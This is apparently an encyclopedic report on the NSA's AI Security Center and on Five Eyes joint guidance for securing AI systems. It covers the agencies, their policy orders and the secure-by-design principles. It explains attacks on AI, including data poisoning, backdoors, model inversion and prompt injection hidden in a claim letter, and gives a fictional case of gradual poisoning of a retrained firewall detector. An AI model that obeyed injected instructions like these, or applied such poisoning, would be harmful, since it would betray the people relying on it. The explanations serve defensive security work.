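# The NSA's AI Security Center and Five Eyes Guidance on Securing AI Systems

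## The agencies, and how they publish joint security advice

The US National Security Agency (NSA) set up the AI Security Center (AISC) in September 2023 to work on the security of artificial intelligence systems. By October 2026 the NSA was calling it the Super Intelligence Security Center, because US agencies are now under orders to write "super intelligence" where the statutes use "artificial intelligence". The new phrase does not mean a system smarter than humans. The center's partners are the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Since late 2023 these agencies have published technical advice on installing AI systems, protecting their training data, connecting them to industrial machinery and supervising them when they act on their own.

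Much of this advice looks like ordinary guidance for IT departments, but it comes largely from intelligence agencies. This raises the question of whether such documents help to make AI a matter of security, which scholars call securitization, or only extend normal computer security to one more kind of software. The answer depends on who the agencies are and what a joint document commits them and its readers to.

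### The NSA's two missions

The NSA has two main jobs, signals intelligence and cybersecurity. Signals intelligence means collecting foreign communications and electronic data for US policymakers and military forces. The cybersecurity work mainly protects national security systems, the government computers that hold classified information or serve military and intelligence work. The NSA describes itself as a combat support agency of the Department of War (the current name of the Defense Department) and as a member of the US intelligence community. Its cybersecurity staff also work on the security of weapons and of the defense industrial base, the companies that supply the military.

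In an interview for Cyber Focus, *Signals Intelligence, Zero Trust, and the Next Generation Workforce* (2024), Dave Luber, then the NSA's director of cybersecurity, explained how the agency's intelligence and defensive work fit together. About five years earlier, the NSA had put its intelligence expertise and its defensive advice into one Cybersecurity Directorate. Analysts learn from intercepted material what foreign hackers are doing, and the directorate turns the findings into instructions for defenders. Before publishing, it has to separate "what we know from how we know it", a phrase Luber also used in the NSA podcast episode *Cybersecurity is National Security*. His example there was a May 2023 guide to finding Chinese hackers who used only an operating system's normal commands and so left little that looked like an attack. More than a dozen companies contributed to the guide.

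This method gives readers the conclusion without the evidence. An agency that also breaks into foreign networks has a reason to keep quiet about some weaknesses, and outsiders cannot tell what it has held back. The problem may be smaller for AI guidance than for warnings about particular hackers. The center's first publication, NSA's *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), cites nineteen works, all public, including papers by Google, academic researchers and the US standards institute NIST. Readers can check most of the advice without access to secrets.

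### The usual co-signers

Six other bodies put their names to that first document, and the same names recur on much of the later guidance.

- The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) is the civilian US cyber agency, which helps companies, local governments and operators of critical infrastructure. It belongs to the Department of Homeland Security, as HSToday's *Five Eyes Countries Release Joint Guidance* notes, and is not an intelligence agency.
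- The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) investigates cybercrime and foreign spying in the United States. It is a police body that also belongs to the intelligence community.
- The Australian Cyber Security Centre (ACSC) is part of the Australian Signals Directorate, Australia's counterpart to the NSA.
- The British National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC-UK) is part of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency.
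- The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security gives public advice on behalf of the Communications Security Establishment (CSE), which by the account in CSE's *Annual Report 2025–2026* has worked in signals intelligence for 80 years.
- The New Zealand National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC-NZ) is part of the Government Communications Security Bureau, which GCSB's *Annual Report 2025* calls the country's lead organisation for both signals intelligence and cyber security.

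Five of the seven signatories, counting the NSA, are signals intelligence agencies or parts of one, and only CISA is wholly outside intelligence. Canada, like the United States, assigns both spying and defence to one agency. CSE's *Annual Report 2024-2025* lists foreign signals intelligence, cyber security and "active cyber operations" in the agency's legal mandate.

The signatories vary from one document to the next. Luber told Cyber Focus that Japan, South Korea and Germany had joined several advisories in 2024. In July 2026 the NSA (2026) and CISA released an information sheet with a Japanese and a Dutch partner, and no other Five Eyes country, on handling reports from security researchers. "Five Eyes guidance" therefore refers to the usual core of signatories, and the cover of each document shows who actually signed it.

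### How a joint document comes about

The NSA sorts its public library by format. A cybersecurity advisory (CSA) usually warns of a particular threat, such as the August 2026 advisory about attacks on Siemens industrial controllers. A cybersecurity information sheet (CSI) gives standing advice, for instance on what a list of a program's components should contain. The NSA also publishes longer technical reports (CTR) and operational risk notices. "Joint" in front of a label means that other agencies signed too. The center's first AI guidance was an information sheet. Some items in the library can be opened only with a Defense Department access card, so the public series may not include everything the NSA has written on a subject.

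One agency leads each publication, and the wording of press releases shows which. In April 2024 the NSA (2024) was "releasing" *Deploying AI Systems Securely* in partnership with the others, whereas in December 2025 it was "joining" CISA and the Australians in a sheet on AI in industrial control. The partners co-sign the document, or "co-seal" it in the agencies' jargon, since each adds its seal. They may also publish it themselves, as the New Zealand centre did when it posted the April 2024 text on its own site a day later, as NCSC-NZ's *Deploying artificial intelligence (AI) systems securely* (2024), with its own short introduction.

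*Deploying AI Systems Securely* is a good example of the format. Its pages are marked TLP:CLEAR, which means anyone may share them. The marking comes from the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels that show recipients how widely they may share information. The strictest label, red, restricts a document to its named recipients. Many US agencies use the protocol when they share information with outside partners, according to the White House's *Doubling Down on Trusted Partnerships* (2024). "Ver. 1.0" appears next to the date, which leaves room for a revision (the NSA's library includes a September 2026 update of an older technical report). A section headed "Scope and audience" identifies the intended readers, and a disclaimer at the end offers the advice "as is", without warranty.

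No official description of how the agencies draft their joint advice appears to be public. The closest is *United in Cyber Defense*, a blog post by Jeff Greene, then head of cybersecurity at CISA. Greene reports that CISA and its partners jointly sealed over 90% of CISA's advisories in 2024, but he does not explain who drafts them, who may object, or whether a seal means that an agency has checked every line. Outsiders have helped with some publications. CISA's *JCDC Success Stories* mentions that members of the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, CISA's partnership with industry, contributed to a 2023 paper on secure software design that CISA and 17 other organisations published. Greene adds that more than 150 experts took part in two exercises that shaped a CISA playbook on AI incidents.

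Outside researchers have had to rely on signatures to study how the agencies work together. *Who Coordinates U.S. Cyber Defense?* (Canbaz, Otal and colleagues, 2025) examines nine joint advisories from November 2024 to August 2025 and links every two agencies that signed the same one, which gives a network of 41 agencies and 442 ties. CISA and the FBI signed all nine advisories, and the NSA signed six. A German domestic intelligence service and a Dutch military one each had 32 different co-signers, more than the Canadian and New Zealand cyber centres, which had 29 each. The method counts every signature as equal joint work, whether an agency wrote half the document or only approved it, so the network is decent evidence of which agencies sign together but very weak evidence of which ones write the advisories. The sample also comes from CISA's own archive, which favours American agencies, and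 consists of threat advisories rather than AI guidance.

For most readers the advice is voluntary, even when it carries agency seals. CISA's *Joint Guidance on Deploying AI Systems Securely* "encourages" organisations to apply the April 2024 document "as applicable", and the document states that its practices may not suit every environment. Someone with the power to do so can later make the same advice mandatory through a separate law, standard or contract.

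The agencies publish jointly partly because they cannot force companies to follow their advice, and several agencies with one position are harder to ignore than one. According to SC Magazine's *Joint alerts are the flip side of persistent engagement strategy*, they neither make nor regulate the private sector's hardware and software, and have no real means of forcing anyone away from a bad product. Rob Joyce, Luber's predecessor at the NSA, argued in the same article that joint releases set hackers back as much as an offensive operation would, because exposing their favourite methods forces them to abandon tools and servers. That is plausible for an advisory on a current campaign, but it hardly applies to general advice on AI, which exposes no particular attacker and helps only if people follow it.

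### The terms the documents use

An imaginary insurance company that uses an AI model to sort claims can illustrate all the terms that follow.

Computer security has three classic aims, and the NSA puts them first among the center's goals for AI systems. Confidentiality means data stays secret, so nobody outside the company reads the claimants' medical records. Integrity means data and software stay as they should be, so nobody can quietly change the model to approve false claims. Availability means the system works when people need it, for example on the morning after a storm.

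Least privilege is the rule that each person and program gets only the access its task requires. The insurer's model has to read claims, so it can open the claims folder but has no access to payroll.

Zero trust is a way of designing networks on the assumption that an intruder will get in, or already has. An older design defends the network's perimeter and trusts whatever is inside it. Luber objected in the NSA podcast that perimeter defenses keep failing, and said researchers had found nine major flaws in such products in the first months of 2024. Under zero trust, a thief who logs in with a stolen staff password has to prove his identity again at the claims database, and the company monitors what he does there.

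These ideas apply to any computer system. The other terms concern AI in particular.

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model. If a departing engineer copies an insurer's weights onto a drive and takes them to his next employer, that company has the model without paying to train it. The NSA calls the weights "the essence of the AI system" and recommends that access to them require two people acting together.

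Data poisoning means altering training data so that the finished model behaves as an attacker wants. For example, a fraud ring might add several hundred invented claims from one garage to the insurer's old records, all labelled "genuine". A model trained on those records may then approve any claim from that garage, even though nobody has broken into the model and its code contains no error.

Prompt injection happens later, when the model is in use. A claimant attaches a letter and hides in it, in white text on a white background, an instruction to approve the claim. Language models receive their owner's instructions and the material to be processed as one stream of text, and they cannot reliably tell the two apart. *Deploying AI Systems Securely* advises companies to check and clean all input. This lowers the risk but cannot be expected to remove it, because an instruction can be worded in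 so many ways.

An agent is an AI system that takes actions through other software instead of only answering. The insurer's first model gives a clerk a payment recommendation, whereas an agent sends the money, writes to the claimant and updates the file. With an agent, the hidden line in the letter produces a bank transfer instead of a bad recommendation that the clerk might have caught. Least privilege therefore matters more, because a successful injection can trigger any action the agent is permitted to take.

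### Four questions for each document

The joint documents differ in length, audience and lead agency, and it is hard to tell from their titles what each one means by AI. Four questions can be used to compare them.

Guidance on protecting weights, data and servers treats AI as an asset to guard. Guidance on protecting something an AI system can reach, such as a power station or a company's bank account, treats AI as an unreliable part of something more valuable, or as a source of danger.

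A thief, a careless employee, a model's own mistakes and a hacker who uses AI as a tool call for different defences, though a single document may name several of these threats.

Security advice can address the company that builds a model, the one that installs it, or the one that only subscribes to it. Because nobody has to follow the advice, it matters whether the company it addresses has both the means and a motive to do so.

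*Deploying AI Systems Securely* explicitly excludes organisations that use AI systems that others run for them, including every business whose staff use a commercial chatbot over the internet. Other omissions are unstated, and readers can find them only by comparing the guidance with related documents.

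## The NSA's AI Security Center

### The announcement of September 2023

General Paul Nakasone announced the AI Security Center on 28 September 2023 at the National Press Club in Washington. He led both the NSA and US Cyber Command, the military command for operations in computer networks, and was about to leave both posts. The center would bring the NSA's existing AI security work into one unit. Nakasone attributed the decision to an internal NSA study of AI, which found a "clear need" to focus on security, according to Matishak's *NSA is creating a hub for AI security, Nakasone says*. The Associated Press report in Fortune, *NSA starts AI security center with eye on China and Russia* (2023), adds that the study identified protecting AI models from theft and sabotage as a major national security challenge. The NSA does not appear to have published the study.

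Nakasone gave two reasons why the work belonged at the NSA. Its director is the national manager for national security systems, responsible for their security whichever department owns them, and the agency has long-standing ties to the defense industrial base. Those departments and defense companies were buying AI and building it into weapons and cyber defenses, and Nakasone expected foreign adversaries to start looking for weaknesses in it.

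That was a forecast, and Axios' *NSA's new project takes aim at foreign AI hacks* (2023) noted that many of the threats had seemingly not yet materialised. The NSA is more definite in a 2025 copy of the center's web page, where it writes that it knows adversaries "are using and testing tools" against AI systems, though it gives no example.

Defense One's *NSA to stand up AI security center* quotes the center's list of tasks at greatest length. The center was to draw on foreign intelligence, write guidelines, develop methods for evaluating AI systems and their risks, and help companies protect their intellectual property. The "end goal" was to promote the secure "development, integration, and adoption" of AI in national security systems and the defense industrial base. So the center's job from the start was to help the military and its suppliers use more AI, and the list did not include deciding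 whether a system was too dangerous to use at all.

*AI Security Center to open at National Security Agency* (Clark, 2023), a Defense Department news story, says the center will "oversee" the development and integration of AI in national security systems. Nakasone's quoted remarks describe advice, evaluation and partnership. They mention no power to approve or refuse anything, so they stop short of the supervision that "oversee" suggests.

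Nakasone put the AI Security Center inside the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, the part of the NSA's Cybersecurity Directorate created in 2020 to work openly with companies. Three NSA staff members, Tahira Mammen, Bradford Kline and Benjamin Wall, describe its role in *AI Collaboration & Partnership* (2025), published in the agency's research journal, *The Next Wave*. The AI Security Center helps protect the AI that the NSA itself uses, but its primary purpose is to work with outsiders. Companies know how their models are built and used, and they see strange activity on their own servers. The NSA can tell them, often from classified intelligence, what a foreign group is planning and which countermeasure they need.

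The shortage of experts was also a practical argument for a single unit. Gregory Allen, a former Pentagon AI official at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, told Axios that few people know how to build AI systems and fewer still know how to secure them. Putting those few together makes them more likely to work on the most important problems.

### Learning, doing and revealing the wrong thing

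Nakasone defined AI security as protecting AI systems from "learning, doing and revealing the wrong thing". Mammen, Kline and Wall sort threats to AI into categories for the center's talks with companies, and three of these categories correspond to his three verbs.

Data poisoning causes a model to learn the wrong thing. The danger continues after the initial training because some systems keep retraining on data they receive in use, and an attacker can keep supplying bad data. Poisoning can also be accidental. Users who carelessly mark a system's wrong answers as right will teach it to repeat them.

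A model does the wrong thing when it fails in operation, after training. In model evasion, the attacker searches for an input that the unaltered model handles badly, such as network traffic shaped to get past an AI detector. Prompt injection also belongs in this category, as do some failures that involve no attacker, such as "hallucination", in which a language model produces a fluent but false statement. The Next Wave also lists operators who trust a system blindly and systems that act with no human in the loop.

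Revealing the wrong thing covers several ways of getting secrets out of a model. In model inversion, an attacker reconstructs training data, such as a recognisable copy of a photograph. Direct access to the model makes this easier, but a patient attacker may manage it with queries alone. Membership inference shows only whether a particular record was in the training data, but that can be enough to do harm. If a hospital trained a model solely on cancer patients, confirming that someone's record was used would reveal that they had been diagnosed with cancer.

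The verbs describe outcomes, so one technique can fall under two of them. The paper lists prompt injection under both doing and revealing, because it can make a model send money or print a confidential file.

Computer security usually assumes an opponent, but the center's scheme also counts a false answer that nobody provoked as a threat. The agencies therefore treat AI as an unreliable component as well as an asset that others want to steal or sabotage. Nakasone's definition does not specify who decides what is "wrong". In practice it must be the system's owner, so a model that faithfully carries out an owner's bad instructions counts as secure.

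Some of the center's work does not fit the three verbs. A fourth category in the journal covers the handling of models from creation to disposal. It includes insiders who tamper with models, file formats that can carry malicious code, and backdoors, which are hidden changes that make a model behave very differently when a certain trigger appears in the input. It also includes the lack of common standards for digital signatures, which would let users confirm that nobody has altered a model. Nakasone listed theft separately, saying that the United States must stop foreign actors from stealing its AI.

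The last two categories concern an adversary's use of AI, either to launch faster and larger cyberattacks or to fabricate text, sound and video. In both, the thing to protect may contain no AI. The paper expresses less concern about one hacker with an AI assistant outdoing an expert than about very large numbers of novices suddenly being able to attempt attacks. It leaves out physical threats, such as armed robots, because the center sits in a cybersecurity directorate.

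An invented story in the same article shows how the center is meant to work. In 2027 a military base relies on a firewall with an AI detector that its maker constantly retrains. Foreign hackers obtain a copy but cannot get past it, so they send the base slightly odd but harmless traffic, which enters the next round of training as "normal". They repeat this with increasingly odd traffic until the detector would classify their attack as normal too. NSA eavesdroppers learn that the group has a detector and later identify which one. The center already has a partnership with the maker, and a company employee with a security clearance joins the center's test team. The team reproduces the attack and finds a way to remove the poisoned data before retraining. The maker sends out the fix, and the attack fails.

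The mechanism in the story is realistic, but the outcome depends on several pieces of luck: the intelligence arrives in time, it identifies the product, and the maker is already a partner. The story is fiction written by the center's own staff, so it describes the plan well but is not evidence that the plan works.

### Orders from the White House and bills in Congress

The NSA's director created the center without new legislation. A year later, on 24 October 2024, President Biden gave it orders in National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25), on AI across the national security agencies. He gave the NSA, acting through the center, 120 days to develop the ability to carry out "rapid systematic classified testing" of AI models for offensive cyber threats. The testers were to assess how much a model could speed up cyberattacks if misused.

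The deadline for having the capability was 21 February 2025, but Biden did not say how many models the center should test, or when. His instructions to other agencies were more specific. The AI Safety Institute, then a new body in the Commerce Department, had 180 days to pursue voluntary tests of at least two of the most advanced models before their release. The Energy Department had to finish a first evaluation of nuclear and radiological risks within 30 days of receiving a model. The Institute was the main contact for companies and led the unclassified tests, while the NSA ran classified tests and had to share its results with the Institute, subject to the rules on classified information. The NSA does not appear to have said publicly whether it met its deadline.

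In NSM-25, Biden also instructed the Defense Department, CISA, the FBI and the NSA, again through the center, to publish unclassified advice on AI vulnerabilities "where appropriate". The subjects were to include training, deployment, the connection of AI to other software, and critical infrastructure. The center had already begun this work, having published its first information sheet six months earlier.

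Neither instruction is still in force. President Trump signed a replacement, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), on 5 June 2026. In the accompanying fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), the White House says the new memorandum rescinds NSM-25, which it calls outdated and blames for burdening AI adoption with "ideological mandates". According to ExecutiveBiz (2026), the new instructions to intelligence agencies are to buy AI faster and work more with commercial suppliers.

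Classified testing nevertheless continued under a separate order that Trump had signed three days earlier. Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the NSA, CISA and the Treasury 60 days, until 1 August 2026, to set up a classified process for measuring what AI models can do in cyber operations. They also had to set the level of ability at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director makes that determination after consulting CISA's director and White House officials.

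The designation has consequences only for companies that agree to them. A developer may ask the government whether a model qualifies. It may then give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive the model, and help choose those partners. Trump expressly ruled out reading the order as a basis for compulsory licensing. A separate clause provides for a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of fixes, led by the Treasury with the NSA and CISA among its advisers.

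The new order gives the NSA a larger role than NSM-25 did. In 2024 the agency had to be able to test models, and since 2026 its director has decided which ones count as especially capable. The center's role is less certain than it was under NSM-25. The new order does not mention the center, so the director may give the testing to any part of the agency.

Members of Congress have tried to establish the center in law. The Senate's bill for the Intelligence Authorization Act for fiscal 2025 provided for an AI security center at the NSA with a test-bed where outside researchers could study companies' models with the companies' consent. In June 2025 members of both parties in the House introduced the Advanced AI Security Readiness Act, which called on the center to write an "AI security playbook" on protecting the most advanced models from theft by foreign states. Both bills concern research and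 advice, and neither proposes authority over AI companies.

### The reorganisation and the new name

In September 2026 the center's position inside the NSA became uncertain. General Joshua Rudd, who had taken over the NSA and Cyber Command that spring, told staff he would reorganize the agency around five "mission centers" for China, cybersecurity, AI, combat support and global intelligence. Matishak (2026), in *Thorough reorganization at NSA will create five 'mission centers'*, reports that the aim is to get intelligence to the battlefield faster. Rudd gave the agency 30 days to start and expects the centers to be fully working by January 2027. DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA plans major reorganization with new AI, China and cyber centers*, also reports an October start.

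Nearly all of this comes from officials who spoke anonymously, and the NSA did not respond to requests for comment. Matishak's sources said the mission centers would replace the existing directorates, but the Washington Post's report, which appeared in Spanish as Infobae's *La Agencia de Seguridad Nacional de Estados Unidos inicia una histórica reestructuración* (2026), left open whether they would replace the old divisions or be added on top of them.

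The AI Security Center's parent, the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, is one of the units whose future Matishak found unclear. The AI Security Center could follow its parent into the cybersecurity mission center and stay among defenders, or it could join the AI mission center, whose remit is not public but may well include using AI for spying. If it joined the AI mission center, the people who look for weaknesses in AI would report to someone whose main interest is in using it. On 20 October 2026, the NSA's website menu still listed the center under its old parent, but this is weak evidence because menus often lag behind reorganisations.

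Earlier attempts to reorganise the NSA give some reason for caution. About a decade ago, the agency tried to merge its offensive and defensive organisations in a restructuring called NSA21, which current and former officials told Matishak they consider a failure. The agency abandoned another plan, EVO25, last year or early this year. Nakasone, who founded the AI Security Center, thinks the new overhaul is "probably needed". He warned that its success will depend on how well the agency carries it out, at a time when many of its staff are nearing retirement (Otto, 2026, *Former NSA chief Nakasone says agency overhaul is ‘probably needed’*).

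The change of name came from Executive Order 14434, "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence", which Trump signed on 29 September 2026. Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* prints it in full. Federal agencies must write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" in letters, reports, websites and policy documents, as far as the law permits. They need not alter earlier regulations, contracts or historical documents, and statutes keep their wording. MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* quotes Trump's explanation that the technology is "not artificial" but "very powerful". The Hindustan Times interpreted the order as an attempt to improve the image of an unpopular technology, and cited a poll in which 71% of respondents wanted stricter safeguards on AI.

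The order keeps the existing statutory definition. A spam filter that made predictions for a human-defined purpose could be AI under that statute in August and is now SI. Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”*, an analysis by lawyers, concludes that the order changes the terminology but not the reach of federal law. It also predicts problems as federal wording diverges from state laws and international standards, which still refer to AI. TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’* points out that researchers already use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system far more capable than people.

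Three weeks after the order, the NSA (2026) called the center the Super Intelligence Security Center when announcing joint advice on incidents during AI testing. Nothing public indicates that its tasks, powers or staff changed with the name. So far, the practical effect is that readers have to search for its documents under two names. Trump's similarly named Super Intelligence Force is a separate, temporary White House group on AI policy under the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton.

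A more substantial change could follow. Trump gave his science adviser 60 days, until 28 November 2026, to propose a statutory definition of super intelligence and to consider whether it should widen or replace the definition of AI. If Congress adopted a definition that covered only the most capable systems, the new name would no longer fit much of what the center has written about, such as simple predictive models in industrial plants.

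### Leadership, staff and output

Nakasone did not say in 2023 who would lead the center or how large it would be. INSA, an association of intelligence agencies and contractors, says in its undated biography *Tahira Mammen* that Mammen became acting chief in December 2023. She joined the NSA in 2005 as a mathematician and had been in charge of cybersecurity at its Texas branch. The agency does not seem to have announced a permanent chief, and it is not clear whether Mammen still holds the post. David Imbordino has led the Cybersecurity Directorate, which oversees the center, since June 2026, according to ExecutiveBiz.

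According to the journal article, the center's staff are AI researchers, data scientists, network specialists and threat analysts. Some come from the Cybersecurity Directorate and others are on loan from the Research Directorate. National laboratories and research centers that universities run for the government also help. The article doesn't give staff numbers, and the center's budget is not public.

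The public output consists mainly of the information sheets that later sections discuss. The NSA's *Artificial Intelligence* news page shows the center releasing one on data security in its own name in May 2025. The journal mentions several other activities that leave little public trace:

- The center examines AI systems in national security networks for weaknesses and signs of tampering, whether or not an adversary is known to be interested in them.
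- It runs an AI Threats Information Exchange, in which companies, academics and agencies compare what they know about current and expected attacks.
- It plans to develop formal security standards, and to oversee evaluations of commercial AI products for use by the military and its suppliers.

The third could become the most powerful, because a company whose product fails an official evaluation may lose its military customers even if the evaluators have no authority over the company.

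Outsiders can hardly judge how well the center does its work. A year after the launch, Nakasone's successor, General Timothy Haugh, told a conference that the center had proved its value. *AI Security Center Keeps DOD at Cusp of Rapidly Emerging Technology*, a Defense Department story by Clark, reported that it was "paying dividends". Neither Haugh nor Clark named a flaw the center had found or an attack it had stopped. Secrecy explains some of this lack of detail, since a public list of weaknesses in military AI would help attackers. A yearly count of systems tested and flaws reported would reveal much less, but the NSA does not publish one for the center.

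### Objections to the NSA as guardian

The main objection to placing AI security at the NSA is that the agency hacks foreign networks, which gives it a motive to keep quiet about flaws. Telling the manufacturer about a flaw makes everyone safer, including the agency's foreign targets, while staying silent lets the agency, and anyone else who finds the flaw, use it. The same person makes the final decisions on both sides, since one officer heads the country's cyber offence, cyber defence and signals intelligence, as the Associated Press noted in Fortune at the launch.

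In 2017 the WannaCry worm disabled computers around the world, including those of British hospitals, and Microsoft said the attackers had used code stolen from the NSA. The agency's offensive side is also growing, according to Infobae's sources, who said that Rudd has revived Tailored Access Operations, the NSA's elite hacking unit, and that its budget will rise significantly. Mammen spent more than ten years in what her biography calls computer network operations, a military term that covers attack and espionage as well as defence.

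The NSA responds that its intelligence mission makes its defensive advice more valuable. In the story of the poisoned firewall, the maker learns of the attack only because the NSA was listening to the attackers, which a purely defensive agency would not have been doing. On whether to disclose or withhold a flaw, the government points to its Vulnerabilities Equities Process, in which officials from several agencies, including the NSA, weigh each newly discovered flaw. The government published the rules in 2017, but individual decisions remain secret.

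Both sides have a point, and which is stronger depends on who uses the AI system. The NSA gains nothing by hiding a weakness in a model that runs only on American military networks. The conflict is sharpest for models that foreigners also use, especially those that anyone can download. Mammen, Kline and Wall write that the center concentrates on commercial and open-source systems, so the conflict could arise in much of its work.

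AI adds a new difficulty to the older debate about software. A manufacturer can usually repair a program within weeks of learning about a flaw. A weakness in what a model has learned may have no reliable repair, and the authors concede that "patching" a model is very new compared with decades of patching software. Publishing such a weakness might then help attackers more than defenders. This gives the NSA a respectable reason to stay silent, but it also makes it harder to recognise when the agency is doing so out of self-interest.

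Executive Order 14409 sets up a voluntary scheme under which the government could receive models with exceptional hacking ability before almost anyone else. The order requires protections for confidentiality and intellectual property, and limits on use, but leaves the details to a framework that the agencies negotiate with developers. A company that takes part has to trust an agency that would find such a model useful for its own operations.

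The other concern is privacy. The NSA is a surveillance agency, AI companies hold many people's private conversations, and the center exists to bring the agency and these companies closer together. This concern played little part in the coverage of the launch, and the reports by the Associated Press, Axios, Defense One and Matishak quote no privacy group. When asked about automation, Nakasone promised that humans would continue to make the decisions, but that does not address privacy.

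An article in The Next Wave calls the protection of private information "paramount" and says that the center's work includes compliance with oversight rules. It also holds the owners of national security systems responsible for choosing models that respect privacy and civil liberties. Its concern, however, is with personal data that a model might reveal. The article says the center's analysis draws on partners' observations of suspicious activity on their AI servers, but it does not explain whether such reports can include what users typed, or what the NSA may do with the reports afterwards.

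Presidential guidance on rights has also become less detailed. NSM-25 had stressed human rights, civil liberties and privacy in the government's use of AI. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, objects in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI* that NSPM-11 mentions constitutional rights and privacy law but tells agencies little about how to respect them. The criticism covers the whole national security establishment, not the center specifically. Older limits on the NSA, such as surveillance statutes and oversight by the congressional intelligence committees, do not depend on either memorandum and still apply.

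## The first allied guidelines, November 2023 and January 2024

The allied agencies published their first joint advice on securing AI in November 2023, when the AI Security Center was two months old. The British NCSC and CISA led that document, which was for organisations that build AI systems. The Australian Signals Directorate led the second, published in January 2024 for organisations that use them. The NSA built on both in its own guidance of April 2024.

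### Who signed in November 2023

Twenty-three agencies from 18 countries signed the NCSC's *Guidelines for secure AI system development*. Three were American (CISA, the NSA and the FBI), and Estonia, Japan and Poland had two each. Some accounts give a different number of countries. The headline of a law firm's briefing, Davis Wright Tremaine's *CISA, UK NCSC, and 17 Other Countries Issue Landmark Joint Guidelines* (2023), implies 19. The error probably comes from the British press release, in which the NCSC counted 17 countries besides Britain, including the United States.

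The group was much wider than the Five Eyes. It included South Korea's National Intelligence Service, along with civilian bodies such as Poland's digital ministry and Nigeria's information technology development agency. Seventeen outside organisations contributed, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Palantir, so some of the companies responsible for security under the guidelines also helped to write them. The agencies do not record who proposed what, so outsiders cannot tell whether the companies softened the text.

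The NSA is listed first among the partners, after the two lead agencies. In its announcement, the NSA (2023) called the guidelines a cybersecurity information sheet and recommended them for national security systems, the Defense Department and the defense industrial base. The guidelines mention none of the three. Rob Joyce, then the agency's cybersecurity director, said that people wished they could go back and build security into the early internet, and that with AI they still had the chance. The announcement does not mention the AI Security Center.

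The guidelines came out less than four weeks after the British government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. *Introducing the guidelines for secure AI*, Claire W's blog post for the NCSC, presents them as a follow-up to the summit. The summit's declaration was about "frontier" AI, meaning the most advanced models, whereas CISA (2023) said the guidelines apply to all types of AI system. In practice the agencies mean all machine learning, in which a computer finds patterns in data without a person programming the rules. The guidelines therefore cover a spam filter that learns from examples, but not one that follows a hand-written list of forbidden words.

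### Secure by design

The main idea in the guidelines, making software "secure by design", had already appeared in an April 2023 paper by CISA and nine other agencies. CISA said that ten agencies was its record for a single document. A revised edition of the paper in October listed 18 organizations on its cover.

The agencies were objecting to the software industry's usual practice, in which a company ships a product quickly, attackers or researchers find the flaws, and customers have to install the company's fixes at their own expense. The October edition, CISA's *Shifting the Balance of Cybersecurity Risk*, defines a product as secure by design when it is built in a way that "reasonably protects" against intruders reaching devices, data and connected infrastructure. This includes being "secure by default", which means that the product resists the most common attacks as delivered, without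 buyers having to change settings or pay extra. The agencies compare this with seatbelts, which come with every new car.

The paper's three principles are that makers should take responsibility for their customers' security, be open about flaws, and make top executives responsible for security. The agencies concede that following these principles may raise development costs, that small companies may struggle to do so, and that the resulting products will still have flaws.

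The October paper extends all three principles to AI. Christine Lai and Jonathan Spring of CISA had already given the reasoning in August, in *Software Must Be Secure by Design, and Artificial Intelligence Is No Exception*. They write that AI is "a type of software system" and that its makers should start with the ordinary precautions. Suppose an attacker wants a model to misread a camera feed. He could search for an image that fools the model, but if the server running the model has a well-known vulnerability, he can break in and change the output directly. Flaws specific to AI therefore matter mostly once the rest of the system is secure.

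This order of priorities is convincing, but secure by design may not work as well for flaws in the model itself. The October paper relies on the observation that a few root causes produce a large share of software flaws. A maker can therefore remove whole classes of flaws at once, for instance by moving to a safer programming language, but no such fix exists so far for prompt injection.

### Providers and users

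The guidelines divide responsibility between a provider, who prepares the data and develops, deploys and maintains the system, and a user, who supplies inputs and receives outputs. The agencies admit that this division is too simple for most modern systems. For example, an insurer may rent a language model from a developer, build a claims assistant on it and offer it to independent brokers. The insurer is then both a user of the developer's model and a provider to the brokers.

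They say that whoever supplies an AI component in such a chain should answer for the security of everyone who later relies on it, because users can seldom see or know enough about a system to judge its risks. The insurer cannot inspect the developer's training data, and the brokers may not know which model they are using. The developer should build protections into the model where possible and make the safest settings the default. It should also tell the insurer about any remaining risks, including those to the insurer's own users, and explain how to use the model securely.

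Davis Wright Tremaine connected this rule to the US National Cybersecurity Strategy of 2023, which called for making software companies legally liable for insecure products. The guidelines create no such liability, and they let the provider judge which risks it can remove and which it may pass on with a warning. Providers cannot yet eliminate prompt injection and have to warn users about it, so users still carry much of the risk that is new with AI. The provider also cannot control how its system is used later, such as whether the insurer lets its assistant make payments.

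### The four stages

The recommendations cover AI systems from design to daily operation. The agencies based much of this advice on existing British and American guidance for ordinary software.

At the design stage, a provider should be confident that AI is the best way to do the task. When choosing a model, it should consider whether a simpler one would do, since large models are harder to interpret. It should treat external models as untrusted code and open them only in an isolated environment, because model files can contain malicious code. If the system can change files or send output to other systems, the provider should restrict what it may do and add fail-safes. This advice dates from 2023, before agents were common, and it remains one of the better defenses against prompt injection because the restrictions still apply when the model follows injected instructions.

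The agencies recommend that, during development, providers hold suppliers of models and data to the same standards as suppliers of other software, and have an alternative ready for any critical system. Providers should record where training data came from, what a model is for and how it is likely to fail. They should also track "technical debt", the shortcuts that save time now and cause trouble later. The agencies expect AI projects to have a lot of it, because development is fast and the field has few settled practices.

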